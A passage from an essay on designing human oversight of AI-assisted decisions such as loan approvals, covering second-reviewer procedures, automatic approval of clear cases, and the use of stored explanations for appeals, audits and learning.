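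Agreement also does not prove that an answer is correct. For 191 of the questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same topic, which differed from the one human coders had given. The configurations were versions of a single model, so they were likely to share mistakes, but a person and an AI can share them too. If a lender's officers and its software both learned from past decisions that undervalued applicants with career breaks, an officer and the software may agree to refuse such an applicant, and because they agree, no second officer will see the file.

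Berger and colleagues reanalyzed existing data, so nobody in their study worked under the procedure. In a real office, a second reviewer would probably guess that she had been sent the file because of a disagreement, and she might then be more careful or wonder which side the AI was on. The lender could hide the reason by also sending her some files on which the first officer and the AI agreed. The study's datasets also weren't limited to borderline cases, and every case had a right answer.

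For borderline loans, the best choice is probably a combination in which officers judge files near the cutoff before seeing the software's output, and a second officer decides the cases where the first disagrees with the software. The evidence for this is indirect, but it limits the extra work to a small part of the workload and makes the most of the officers' own knowledge. It also serves the second purpose of sign-off, because at least one person has chosen every final verdict without prompting. Where the first officer was outvoted, the record should show who made the final choice.

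Clear cases need less human review. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time about applicants who score above 85, the lender could approve them automatically, subject to the law on automated decisions, and check a random sample.

### Why keep explanations at all

An organisation that withholds explanations from reviewers needn't stop producing them. It can store them with the file and use them after the decision.

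Applicants need explanations to appeal, since they can hardly object to a factor nobody has told them about. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that deployers should explain high-risk AI decisions without waiting for a request, and that people should be able to follow up with a formal complaint if an organisation doesn't comply. An appeal also puts some of an explanation's persuasive force to good use, because applicants, unlike an officer with 59 other files, have every reason to look for the weak point in the case against them.

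For an audit, explanations are more useful in bulk than one at a time. An officer who reads "career break" under a single refusal can't tell that it stands in for sex, but an auditor with 5,000 refusals can count how often it appears for women and for men. This works if the lists of factors accurately show what changed the score. It is much less reliable with paragraphs from a language model, which may leave out the real influence every time. In that case, the auditor should also change one fact in the file, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes.

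Auditors also need to know what the reviewer saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could show six months later what was on the screen, the confidence score and the model version. If an organisation changes its explanations without keeping the old ones, it can't discover that a rise in approvals began the day it introduced a more persuasive explanation.

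Explanations can also help people learn, though the timing may matter. Berger and colleagues cite early evidence from education that AI can harm learning when students rely on it too heavily, and other work that found benefits when people first tried to solve the problem themselves. An officer who compares her reasons with the software's at the end of the week, after the loans have been decided, might discover that she regularly overlooks short credit histories. Explanations can also reveal faults for developers to fix, as when the user noticed that the mood meter ignored the word "not".
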